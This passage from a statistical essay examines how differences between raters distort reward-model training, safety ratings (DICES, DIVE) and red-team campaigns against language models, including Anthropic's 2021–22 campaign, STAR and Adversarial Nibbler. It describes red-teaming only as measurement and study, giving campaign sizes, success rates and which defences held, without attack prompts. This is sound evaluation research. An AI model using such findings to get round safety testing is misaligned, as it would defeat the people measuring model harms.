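The logistic curve flattens toward 100%, so the rater with the large gap cannot raise the pooled probability much. More data doesn't help, because 0.79 is the correct probability for this pair of raters. Small gaps shrink far less. If both gaps were a tenth as large, their average would be 0.175 and the pooled estimate 0.174. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each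 follow their own.

They also derive a correction. The pooled probability is roughly the logistic function σ at the average gap, plus half its second derivative there times the variance of the gaps between people:

σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance

In the example, the first term is 0.852 and the second is −0.069, so the sum is 0.783, close to the true value of 0.788. Shirali and colleagues show that standard estimation methods cannot recover the variance from anonymous labels, but two labels from the same person make it possible to estimate. If each of the two raters judged the pair twice, with independent errors, both answers would favour A 64.7% of the time. Two answers from randomly drawn people would both favour A 62.0% of the time, and the difference reflects how much the raters vary.

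Another solution is to have both raters label every pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Among those, the log-odds of A are 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and dividing by two gives exactly 1.75. But this discards 39% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues tested this approach with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9%.

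*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need rater identifiers. In its model, people decide faster when there is a larger gap between how much they value the two options, so response times provide information about the strength of a preference that choices alone don't. The method recovers the average gap even if each person gives only one label. It assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before deciding, which may not hold if some raters are hasty and others careful. The paper's real data came from choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

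### When pooling changes the order

If everyone ranks the responses the same way and judges every pair, shrinkage changes the size of the gaps between responses but not the order of the responses. Differences in taste can change the order. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the second gives 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a pooled model ranks it first.

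Pooled training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the other responses in the dataset, a rule known as the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers sampled. In another of the paper's examples, the top response changes when a third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%.

Differences in scale can also reverse a ranking if different raters judge different pairs. Xing gives three responses, A, B and C, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the raters who compare A with B have a scale of 0.4, those who compare A with C have 0.2, and those who compare B with C have 2. The better response wins 60%, 60% and 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But B wins 64% of all its comparisons and A only 60%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. Assigning raters to pairs at random would prevent this.

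Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from the public voting site Chatbot Arena to see whether real votes fit a single set of scores. Circular patterns, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small. Because the votes come from many people and prompts, the excess could come from differences in taste as well as in scale.

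### Weighting by label or by person

Ordinary training also weights each rater by their number of labels. Suppose four raters compare pairs of equally good responses, one of which is a unit longer. One rater likes length, with a slope of +1, and provides 80% of the labels. The other three dislike it, each with a slope of −1, and share the remaining 20%.

If every label counts equally, the longer response wins with probability 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64, so the pooled slope is about +0.57. If every person counts equally, the probability is 0.25 × 0.73 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.38 and the slope is about −0.47. The same labels can therefore produce a reward model that favours long answers or one that penalises them, depending on the weighting. Both slopes are closer to zero than the corresponding averages of the raters' own slopes, +0.6 and −0.5, because pooling shrinks them.

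Medical statisticians face this choice whenever large and small hospitals get different results. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, distinguishes an average over individuals from an average over clusters and treats the choice between them as part of defining the research question. Analysts can estimate the average over clusters by dividing each observation's weight by the size of its cluster. Multilevel models can be biased for both averages when cluster size is related to the outcome, according to *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*.

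For a reward model meant to represent a population, weighting by label is hard to defend because it gives the most influence to the busiest raters, who weren't chosen to represent anyone. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) avoids the issue in its theory by assuming that each comparison goes to a rater drawn uniformly at random, in which case the two weightings agree on average. When workloads are unequal, weighting by person reduces precision. With 1,000 labels in the example, the weighted estimate has about as much random error as 346 equally weighted labels, and a rater with only a few labels would have a large effect on the result. The four raters are not a good sample of the public under either weighting.

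### Estimating taste from few labels

Estimating a separate coefficient for each rater works badly when raters give few labels. Each coefficient depends on one person's data, so recruiting more people never makes it more accurate. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) explains how errors in the rater coefficients also bias the shared coefficients, which statisticians call the incidental parameter problem. With only two comparisons per rater, giving each rater a position coefficient makes the estimate of a shared slope converge to twice its true value.

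Conditional logit avoids estimating the rater coefficients. It takes as given how many times each rater chose the first response, and uses which comparisons those were to estimate the shared slopes. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) argues that ordinary fixed effects are fine when the set of groups is fixed and each group has plenty of data. Anthropic's HH data, which averages 1,473 comparisons per rater, is closer to that situation than PRISM, which averages 18.

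The best-fitting taste slope is also infinite for a rater who chooses the longer response every time. With five comparisons, a rater whose true slope is +1 has a 21% chance of doing this. Cattelan describes the same problem for sports teams that win every match, and discusses penalties that keep the estimate finite.

Random effects apply such a penalty, and weaken it as evidence about a rater accumulates. If two responses differ by one unit of length and a rater is about equally likely to choose either, one comparison estimates the rater's slope for length with a variance of about 4. If these slopes vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, partial pooling keeps about 0.25 / (0.25 + 4/m) of a rater's estimated deviation from the average after m comparisons, which is 24% after five comparisons, 76% after fifty and 94% after 250. Raj found a similar advantage with ratings, where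 separate fits for each person reduced prediction error by 7.0% and partial pooling by 8.6%.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with 4,096 features per response. A few dozen choices are too few to estimate 4,096 weights for one user, so the method learns up to 20 directions that all users share and gives each user a weight on every direction. Each weight combines a population average with a personal deviation, and it can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. In synthetic data with opposed tastes, the method reached 89% accuracy with a single direction, while an earlier method that allowed only positive weights stayed at chance.

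With real data, the personal deviations did not help. For 60 new users from Community Alignment, deviations learned from five comparisons per user lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and deviations learned from up to 50 never beat the population average. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that PRISM participants had stable differences in how much they rewarded length, but with a median of six conversations each, the estimates for individuals were poor. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11.

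### Why a design effect for a mean does not carry over

Clustering can still be harmful despite these results, because a few raters can distort the population average. The design effect applies only to the variance of the mean. A reward model has many coefficients, and one rater's habits may affect some strongly and others not at all.

Suppose 40 raters each make 250 comparisons, their tastes for length have a standard deviation of 0.5, and every pair differs by one unit of length. If the order of the responses is random, knowing that a rater chose the first response in one pair barely helps predict whether they will choose the first in another. The ICC of those choices is close to zero, so clustering might seem not to matter.

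A rater who likes length pushes the length coefficient up in every comparison. With 10,000 independent labels, that coefficient would have a variance of about 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004. Differences between raters add 0.25 / 40 = 0.00625. The total is about 17 times the variance with independent labels, so the data measure how much people like length about as precisely as 600 independent labels would. For a feature that varies independently of length, such as factual accuracy, a preference for length acts as ordinary noise. If raters value accuracy equally, the variance of its coefficient stays near 0.0004.

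The damage therefore depends on whether personal tastes correlate with features that vary in the training pairs and that the reward model can learn. A preference that comes from a rater's mood, or from a memory that nothing in the text reflects, mostly weakens the signal. A preference for length or bullet points can change what the model rewards, and training a language model against that reward can then exaggerate the preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a reward model trained on English data that favoured longer responses led to outputs substantially longer than the typical responses in its training data.

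Eldagla and colleagues provide the closest real-world check. On Community Alignment, removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The population average learned from 140 users beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on 60 people outside the training set, so it generalized beyond the training users' tastes. The method detected strong tastes that the researchers planted in synthetic data and in PRISM, but it may have missed weaker ones. Because many people shared the labeling, the study cannot show what happens when one person with an unusual taste provides most of the labels.

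## Safety ratings in which many people judge the same conversations

Measuring rater effects requires data in which many people judge the same material. Most safety annotation uses three to five raters per conversation, too few to distinguish precisely between a harsh panel and a harmful conversation. Google researchers therefore designed DICES, a dataset with far more raters per conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The cleaned data contain 60 to 104 ratings per conversation from a pool of 252 people, or 101,286 conversation-rater pairs. Because the chatbot was LaMDA, an early Google system, the share of unsafe replies does not show how safe current models are, and the data are more useful as evidence about raters.

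In the first two of three collection phases, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and each person saw about a third of them. In the third phase, 104 American raters each judged all 350 conversations in a new set. The researchers recruited this panel to balance age and ethnic groups.

Raters answered 24 questions per conversation in the first two phases and 16 in the third, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. If there was no "yes", a single "unsure" made the rating unsure. Otherwise it was safe. This rule magnifies small differences in how readily raters answer "yes". A rater who has a 2% chance of answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently, will rate 28% of conversations unsafe. A rater with a 4% chance will rate 48% unsafe. Of the 36,400 ratings in the third phase, just over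 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team removed 31 raters as unreliable. They looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or finished unusually fast or slowly, then checked each case by hand. Some of these people were surely careless, but a sincere rater who finds almost everything unsafe could also fail the first two checks. The remaining raters therefore probably look more alike than the original pool did.

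### Separating raters from conversations

The third phase is a crossed design like the table of Ana, Ben and Cho, so differences between raters' averages cannot come from the conversations they received. A rater's share of unsafe ratings has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone, so two people who flag 20% and 45% of the conversations almost certainly differ in severity.

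In the first two phases, not every rater judged every conversation, but each conversation still had 60 to 70 raters and each rater judged hundreds of conversations. This overlap is enough for a multilevel model to estimate how much ratings vary between raters and between conversations. As in the small table, the model can't separate taste from error in the remaining variation, because each rater gave each conversation only one overall rating.

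### Four models of the same ratings

Homan and colleagues treat the three answers as steps on a hidden scale of perceived risk. In their simplest model, the null model, the position of a conversation on a rater's scale is

perceived risk = rater effect + conversation effect + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which sets the units of the scale. The rater answers "safe" if perceived risk is below a lower cut-off, "unsafe" if it is above an upper one, and "unsure" if it is between them. Statisticians call this an ordinal probit model. The rater and conversation effects are random effects. The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values.

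The demographic model adds race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. These effects are additive, so the gap between women and men is the same in every ethnic group. In the intersectional model, the effects of gender, age, education and phase can differ by ethnic group. Homan and colleagues found, for example, that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely.

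Another set of models covers the 656 conversations that experts had graded as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. These models include the degree of harm as a predictor, and one version gives each rater a separate slope for it. That version can distinguish between two raters with the same overall severity when one reacts strongly to the worst conversations and the other flags mild and extreme ones at similar rates.

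### How much of the variation comes from raters

The shares of variance below, one for each source, are calculated from the published estimates for the null model. Homan and colleagues do not report these shares themselves.

Their table gives standard deviations of 2.329 for raters and 2.439 for conversations, but these are exponentials of the actual values. The matching table for the expert-graded conversations lists an impossible correlation of 1.013, and the coefficients in both tables are exponentials of values the paper lists elsewhere. The calculation therefore takes the logarithm of each standard deviation, squares it, and adds 1 for the noise.

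| Source | Published figure | Standard deviation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.439 | 0.892 | 0.795 | 32% |
| Raters | 2.329 | 0.845 | 0.715 | 28% |
| Remainder | fixed by the model | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Raters and conversations together account for 60% of the variance. Homan and colleagues' estimate of the same quantity, a conditional R-squared, is 0.588. Without the logarithms, the calculation would give 92%. Given the uncertainty in the rater estimate, the raters' share of the variance is between roughly 25% and 33%. The null model for the expert-graded conversations gives 30%.

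The rater therefore affects a safety rating almost as much as the conversation does. Under the null model, a rater of average severity has a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. That chance rises to 45% for a rater one standard deviation more severe and falls to 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient.

These shares depend on which conversations are rated. All 1,340 came from attempts to provoke the chatbot. Adding thousands of harmless exchanges about recipes would make the conversations more varied and reduce the raters' share, even if every rater behaved as before. Counting a conversation as unsafe after one "yes" may also inflate the raters' share compared with asking a single overall question.

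### What 36,400 ratings are worth

In the third phase, the crossed formula for the variance of a mean reduces to dividing each share by the number of raters, conversations or ratings behind it:

0.285 / 104 + 0.317 / 350 + 0.398 / 36,400 = 0.00365

The inverse is about 270, so the 36,400 ratings estimate the average on the hidden scale about as precisely as 270 independent ratings would. This assumes that the shares from the whole dataset also hold for the third phase.

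The effective sample size is somewhat larger when an evaluator reports the percentage of unsafe ratings, because dividing a continuous scale into "unsafe" and everything else weakens the correlations. The correlation between two ratings by one person falls from 0.28 to about 0.18, and the correlation between two ratings of one conversation falls from 0.32 to about 0.20. With these values, the effective sample size is about 440, which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points around 33%. The margin would be 0.5 points if the ratings were independent.

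Raters account for about three quarters of that uncertainty. Even if five people all judged an unlimited number of conversations, they would provide at most about 28 effective observations, so the margin of error would be at least about 17 points. This margin does not apply if a developer trusts one trained panel to define what counts as unsafe, but the result then depends on that panel's standards. In the third phase, the crowd's majority disagreed with a trust-and-safety expert on 34% of conversations, and the expert was stricter in nearly all of those cases.

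*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same study, recommends large rater pools. If money is short, it favors giving each person fewer conversations so that more people can judge each one. It adds that shorter assignments may reduce fatigue and exposure to harmful content.

### Do demographic groups explain the differences?

In Homan and colleagues' results, the rater variance does not fall sharply once a model includes ethnicity, age and gender, though it should if they explained most of the differences between raters. The variance is 0.71 in the null model, 0.81 in the demographic model and 0.65 in the intersectional model, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. However, the marginal R-squared, the share of variance that the demographic variables and phase explain, rises from 0 to 0.28.

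One reason for the mismatch is that the models were probably fitted to different sets of ratings. Forty-four raters gave no race or ethnicity, and regression software normally drops any row with a missing predictor. The models' predictive scores support this explanation. Each score is the sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the ratings when predicting each one from the others. Adding demographics improves the score by 16%, from −56,411 to −47,374. The null model already estimates each person's severity from hundreds of ratings, so adding age or ethnicity could hardly help that much. Summing over 16% fewer ratings would produce the same change.

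For the expert-graded conversations, the score changes by 25%. Most of those ratings come from the third phase, in which everyone reported an ethnicity, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole change. The null models are therefore a poor baseline for measuring what demographics add.

The marginal R-squared also includes variance explained by the phase of collection, which is not a characteristic of a person. The third phase had different conversations, fewer questions and only American raters. The reported value of 0.28 seems to leave rater and conversation variance out of the total. If the total included them, the published standard deviations would imply a conditional R-squared of 0.72, but the paper gives 0.60. Including them reduces the share explained by demographics and phase to about 13%, which is still hard to reconcile with a rater variance that barely changed.

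Comparing models fitted to the same rows of data avoids most of these difficulties. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their geographic background. They first removed people with missing answers, then fitted a model with random effects for raters and items, and measured how far the rater variance fell when they added group variables.

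The eight datasets are PRISM, the 990-conversation part of DICES, two sets of judgements about generated images (DIVE and CulturalFrames), and four about harmful text (NLPositionality, D3, CREHate and Severity). The demographic variables were age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. A "cultural zone" is a group of countries with similar results in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

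| Dataset | Raters | Fall in rater variance from demographics | Fall from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| DIVE | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
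| Severity | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

On average, demographics explained 5.25% of the rater variance and cultural zones explained 5.08%. The two largest figures are the least convincing. In NLPositionality, demographics seemed to explain 10.5% of the variance but did not significantly improve the model's fit, which can happen when extra coefficients capture chance differences between raters. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between zones may come partly from the images. The figure for D3 is low because that dataset did not record ethnicity.

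In the DICES data, adding cultural zone to demographics reduced the rater variance by a further 6.5%, bringing the total reduction to about 13%. If that proportion also applies to the 28% share from the null model, age, gender, ethnicity and cultural zone explain about 4% of all the variation in ratings, and differences between people who match on all of these explain about 25%. Combining the two results gives only a rough estimate, because Saakyan and colleagues used 306 conversations and a somewhat different model. Group membership and personal traits also explained little in *PluriHarms* (2026), where 13 demographic and psychological features accounted for 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions.

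A demographically balanced panel can prevent one group's views from dominating, but it does little for precision. Ten people chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity still have most of the differences in severity that any other ten would have. An analyst therefore cannot replace rater identifiers with demographic labels when calculating a margin of error.

Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral values or individual rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than broad demographic categories did. They still recommend recruiting raters by demographics and culture because measuring values is costly.

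### Reactions to more harmful conversations

Demographics could also affect how strongly people react to worse content. Homan and colleagues highlight Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of rating a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the increase is 11 percentage points.

However, only ten raters identified as Indigenous. The paper also reports that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval (0.79 to 15.71) includes 1, which means no difference. The 3.12 figure is also an exponentiated probit coefficient, which cannot be read as a ratio of odds or probabilities.

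In the models with a separate slope for each rater, the average slope for degree of harm is 0.46 on the logarithmic scale, and the individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.16. Adding the intersectional terms, which include letting the slope differ by ethnicity, reduces the variance of the individual slopes by only about 5%. Adding individual slopes to the demographic model improves its predictive score by 39 points, while adding the intersectional terms improves it by 6. All of these models include the demographic variables, so missing ethnicity does not distort these comparisons as it does comparisons with the null model.

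The predictive test favours individual slopes because it holds out one rating at a time and keeps the rest of that person's ratings. A model can fit a familiar rater's habits and still be unable to predict how a new rater will behave. Leaving out whole raters would test demographics more fairly, because demographics are all an evaluator knows about someone who has not yet rated anything.

Individual slopes are still a minor source of variation compared with overall severity. Going from a benign to an extreme conversation raises an average rater's perceived risk by about 0.6 units, less than the 0.88 units that separate an average rater from one who is one standard deviation more severe. The correlation between a rater's slope and their overall severity, published as 1.013, is really about 0.01, with a range from −0.30 to 0.33. How often a rater flags conversations is therefore a poor guide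 to whether they distinguish mild harm from extreme harm.

### Ratings of generated images

The DIVE dataset extends this kind of study from conversations to text-to-image models. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, rating how harmful they found each pair on a five-point scale and how harmful they thought others would find it.

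DIVE has fewer ratings than the third phase of DICES (31,980 compared with 36,400) but six times as many raters. If its ratings had the same correlations as the unsafe verdicts in DICES, they would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent ratings, compared with 440 for the DICES phase. This is the advantage of the design that Homan and colleagues recommend, but 50 ratings per person describe each individual less precisely than 350.

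Agreement in DIVE was low, with a reliability of 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. This is partly because the researchers prioritized images on which an earlier panel had disagreed. The statistic also doesn't separate raters' severity from taste and error, so it is not comparable with the 28% rater share in DICES.

Differences between groups were statistically clear but small. When a woman and a man rated harm to themselves, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. When a Black and a White rater were compared, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score. If the underlying scores followed a normal curve, a 55% chance would mean that gender explains less than 1% of the variance in single ratings.

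An evaluator's choice of question can change the size of these gaps. When people judged how harmful others would find an image, the 55% fell to 52% and the 57% to 53%. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also finds that women and non-White annotators distinguished less between harm to themselves and harm to others. One explanation it considers is that the images more often depicted people like them.

### Small average differences and large local ones

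A group of raters can have nearly the same average severity as everyone else and still disagree sharply with them about particular items. In one example from Homan and colleagues, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so the majority verdict would depend on which group made up most of the panel. Race still accounts for only about 11% of the variance among those 48 ratings, because many people in each group disagreed with their own majority.

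Rastogi and colleagues looked for such items by simulating small panels. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They kept the images that the first panel called unsafe and the second called safe in at least half of the draws. Among 450 images in the bias category, they found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or about 6% of the category. An evaluation that reported only the average harm score would not reveal these disagreements.

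Saakyan and colleagues estimated that, in most of the datasets they examined, roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive. They sorted countries into four quadrants according to whether their values were more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive when they put the chance above 50% that a majority in one quadrant would call it unsafe while majorities in all the others would call it safe.

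This threshold is lenient, and some quadrants had as few as three ratings for an item. If culture made no difference, everyone had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, and two quadrants supplied five raters each, the method would still class the item as culturally sensitive about 30% of the time. If everyone's chance were 20%, it would do so 9% of the time. Raising the threshold to 70% reduces the average rate across datasets from 10.5% to 3.4%, and raising it to 90% reduces the rate to 0.4%.

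The evidence from DICES is stronger because each conversation had about 52 ratings from only two quadrants, one containing the United States and the other India. Of these conversations, 13.1% passed the 50% threshold and 7.5% passed the 70% threshold. The quadrant containing India accounted for 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations. But the analysis treats ratings within a quadrant as independent, even though they all came from the same few dozen people, so a few severe raters could make many conversations count as sensitive. Randomly reassigning raters between the quadrants, with each rater's ratings kept together, and repeating the analysis would show how many of the 130 could arise from individual severity alone.

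## Red-team campaigns in which a few people make most attacks

The raters in DICES and DIVE judged conversations and images researchers assigned to them. Red-teamers write their own material, and many campaigns let them decide how much to write. A few people can then produce most of the attempts, and their skill, habits and interests shape the results.

### Anthropic's 2021–22 campaign

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes the best documented early case, a campaign that Anthropic ran from November 2021 to June 2022. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Each attempt was a chat with the assistant, usually lasting one to four turns.

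The assistant ran on twelve systems, one for each combination of three model sizes and four designs. The first design was a plain language model, and the second was the same model with a prompt that encouraged harmless behaviour. The third, called rejection sampling, generated 16 responses and showed the tester only the two least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

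About 50 people made about 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid testers on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and they could choose to do more sets, so each person's workload depended on how much they wanted to earn.

Every attempt has two measures of success. Testers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. A preference model, a reward model trained here to recognise harmful responses, also scored each of the assistant's messages. The researchers call the lowest of these scores the minimum harmlessness score, and lower values mean more harmful output.

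### What 38,961 attempts are worth

If workloads were equal within each group, the 50 busiest people made about 623 attempts each and the other 274 made about 28 each. The mean workload is 120 attempts, but a randomly chosen attempt comes from someone who made about 504 on average. This average is the m* in the formula for unequal workloads. It is also the lowest value that fits the 80% figure, because any inequality within either group would raise it.

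With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 26.2 and the effective sample size is about 1,490. The ICC is an assumption, since Anthropic's researchers did not publish one. The table shows how much the results depend on it. The margins of error are for a success rate of 35%, roughly the rate the testers reported.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
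| 0 | 1.0 | 38,961 | 0.5 points |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 6,460 | 1.2 points |
| 0.05 | 26.2 | 1,490 | 2.4 points |
| 0.10 | 51.3 | 760 | 3.4 points |
| 0.20 | 101.7 | 380 | 4.8 points |

The occasional testers contribute more information than their share of the attempts suggests. With an ICC of 0.05 and the most efficient weights, the data would carry as much information as about 4,260 independent attempts, and the 274 occasional testers, who made a fifth of the attempts, would supply 77% of it. Those weights are appropriate only if busy and occasional testers are equally good at the task. Anyone can check this assumption and the ICC, because Anthropic released the data with an identifier for each tester.

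### Estimating each tester's effectiveness

Anthropic's researchers used a linear mixed model, also called a multilevel model, to estimate how good each tester was at producing a low harmlessness score. They plotted the estimates with 95% confidence intervals and concluded that some testers were particularly effective and others were not.

Partial pooling shrinks the estimates for occasional testers most. If the ICC were 0.05, a tester with 28 attempts would keep about 60% of their estimated deviation from the overall mean, and one with 623 attempts would keep 97%. The plot is therefore most informative about the testers who made the most attempts.

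The researchers then asked whether differences between testers could explain the differences between models. Appendix A.3 of the paper gives the specification, which in words is

score = model size + design + size × design + intent + platform + tester effect + remainder

They fitted the model once for self-rated success and once for the minimum harmlessness score. Size, design and their interaction are fixed effects, so each of the twelve systems has its own average. "Platform" is 1 for Mechanical Turk and 0 for Upwork. Before each conversation, testers wrote a short description of what they planned to do, and "intent" is the preference model's harmfulness score for that description. It is included because some people may attempt worse things than others. The tester effect is a random intercept, a random effect that raises or lowers all of one person's scores by the same amount.

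The main comparison of models still held after these adjustments. The rejection-sampling systems were the hardest to attack, and the harmless prompt made little difference compared with the plain model. The appendix describes this result without giving coefficients or variance components, so readers cannot tell how much the gaps between models changed.

A random intercept also assumes that a tester who is good against one model is equally good against the others. That assumption fails for a tester whose favourite approach works only on the RLHF models. The earlier formula for comparing two systems includes this effect as the interaction of rater and system, but the statistical model in the appendix has no term for it.

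The omission may matter little in this campaign. The largest RLHF model received 3,081 attempts. If every tester made the same share of their attempts on it, m* for that model would be about 40. An interaction that accounted for 1% of the variance would then produce a design effect of 1.4. At 5%, the design effect would be 2.9, so a narrow gap between two models could still be less certain than it looks.

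### What random assignment protects

Anthropic assigned testers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking, so a skilled tester was no more likely to face one model than another. When the same person attacks several models, their skill largely cancels out of the comparison, as a rater's severity does. If each person attacked only one model, skill would still balance on average, but one very prolific tester could skew the result.

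This protection applies only to models available at the same time. The rejection-sampling and RLHF systems relied on data from attacks on the prompted model, so they must have joined the campaign later. By then, some testers had probably left and others had gained practice. The tester effect in the mixed model corrects for changes in who took part, but not for individual testers getting better.

Random assignment does not make the overall success rate representative of the average tester, because testers decided how many attempts to make. If the 50 busiest people succeeded 40% of the time and everyone else 15%, the overall rate would be 35%, but the average person's rate would be 19%. If the busiest succeeded 30% of the time and everyone else 55%, the overall rate would still be 35%, but the average person's rate would be 51%. The overall rate also depends on how many attempts each model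 received, and 46% of them went to the largest prompted model because Anthropic needed training data from it.

Even a comparison between models depends on how many attacks each tester made. If a safety measure stops the tactics of the most active testers but not those of occasional testers, the data will show a larger improvement than they would if everyone had made the same number of attacks.

### Judging whether an attempt succeeded

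Testers rated their own attempts, so a high success rate can mean that a tester attacks well or that they are quick to call a response harmful. The tester effect in the model for self-rated success combines the two.

To see how subjective the ratings were, Anthropic asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attempts, half of them on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the person who made the attempt was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The figure is low partly because kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as serious a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. When the researchers counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, kappa rose to 0.49, or 0.55 among the three reviewers alone.

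If about 35% of ratings were successes, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about 77% of attempts and disagreed on nearly one in four. Kappa doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from rater severity, taste or error.

The reviews are also clustered by reviewer. Only Upwork workers did this task, and a survey of their well-being drew on a pool of 15 people. If those 15 wrote all 3,000 reviews, they averaged 200 each. Suppose they also differed in severity as much as the DICES raters did, with an ICC of about 0.18 for unsafe verdicts. The 3,000 reviews would then estimate how often the wider public would call these attempts successful about as precisely as 80 independent reviews, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

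The preference model applies one standard to every attempt, but that standard also comes from the testers. After each message, the tester saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained the preference model on the choices made in attacks on the largest prompted model. If the busiest 50 people made 80% of those attacks too, the automatic score mostly reflects their idea of harm.

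Anthropic also trained the RLHF systems to maximise the preference model's score, which gives them an advantage on that measure. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack by the preference model's scores, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Adjusting for tester skill cannot settle which measure is right. Rejection sampling was the strongest defence on both measures.

Later studies had different people do the attacking and the judging. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which 225 people tried to make a Google model break a rule. Two other people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Agreement was 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa, and 0.47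 with the ratings reduced to yes or no. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. For example, raters differed on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule.

Weidinger and colleagues also found that judges who belonged to the group under attack said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 41% for other judges. Group membership mattered less among attackers. Members got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of attempts and non-members in 29%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

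For hate speech and stereotypes together, the difference between judges had a p-value of 0.01. The test compared proportions and treated the ratings as independent, although 286 people supplied all the ratings in the study. A design effect of 2 would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

A campaign can have many attackers and very few judges. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) was a public challenge to find prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe images. Of the 214 people who tried a prompt, 88 submitted at least one. Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals then judged each of about 1,500 submissions, an average of more than 500 judgements per rater. The researchers mixed in examples with known answers, and the raters were right about image safety 92% of the time. These checks guard against carelessness, but 14 people still set the standard for what counts as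 unsafe, and Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

### Which harms a campaign finds

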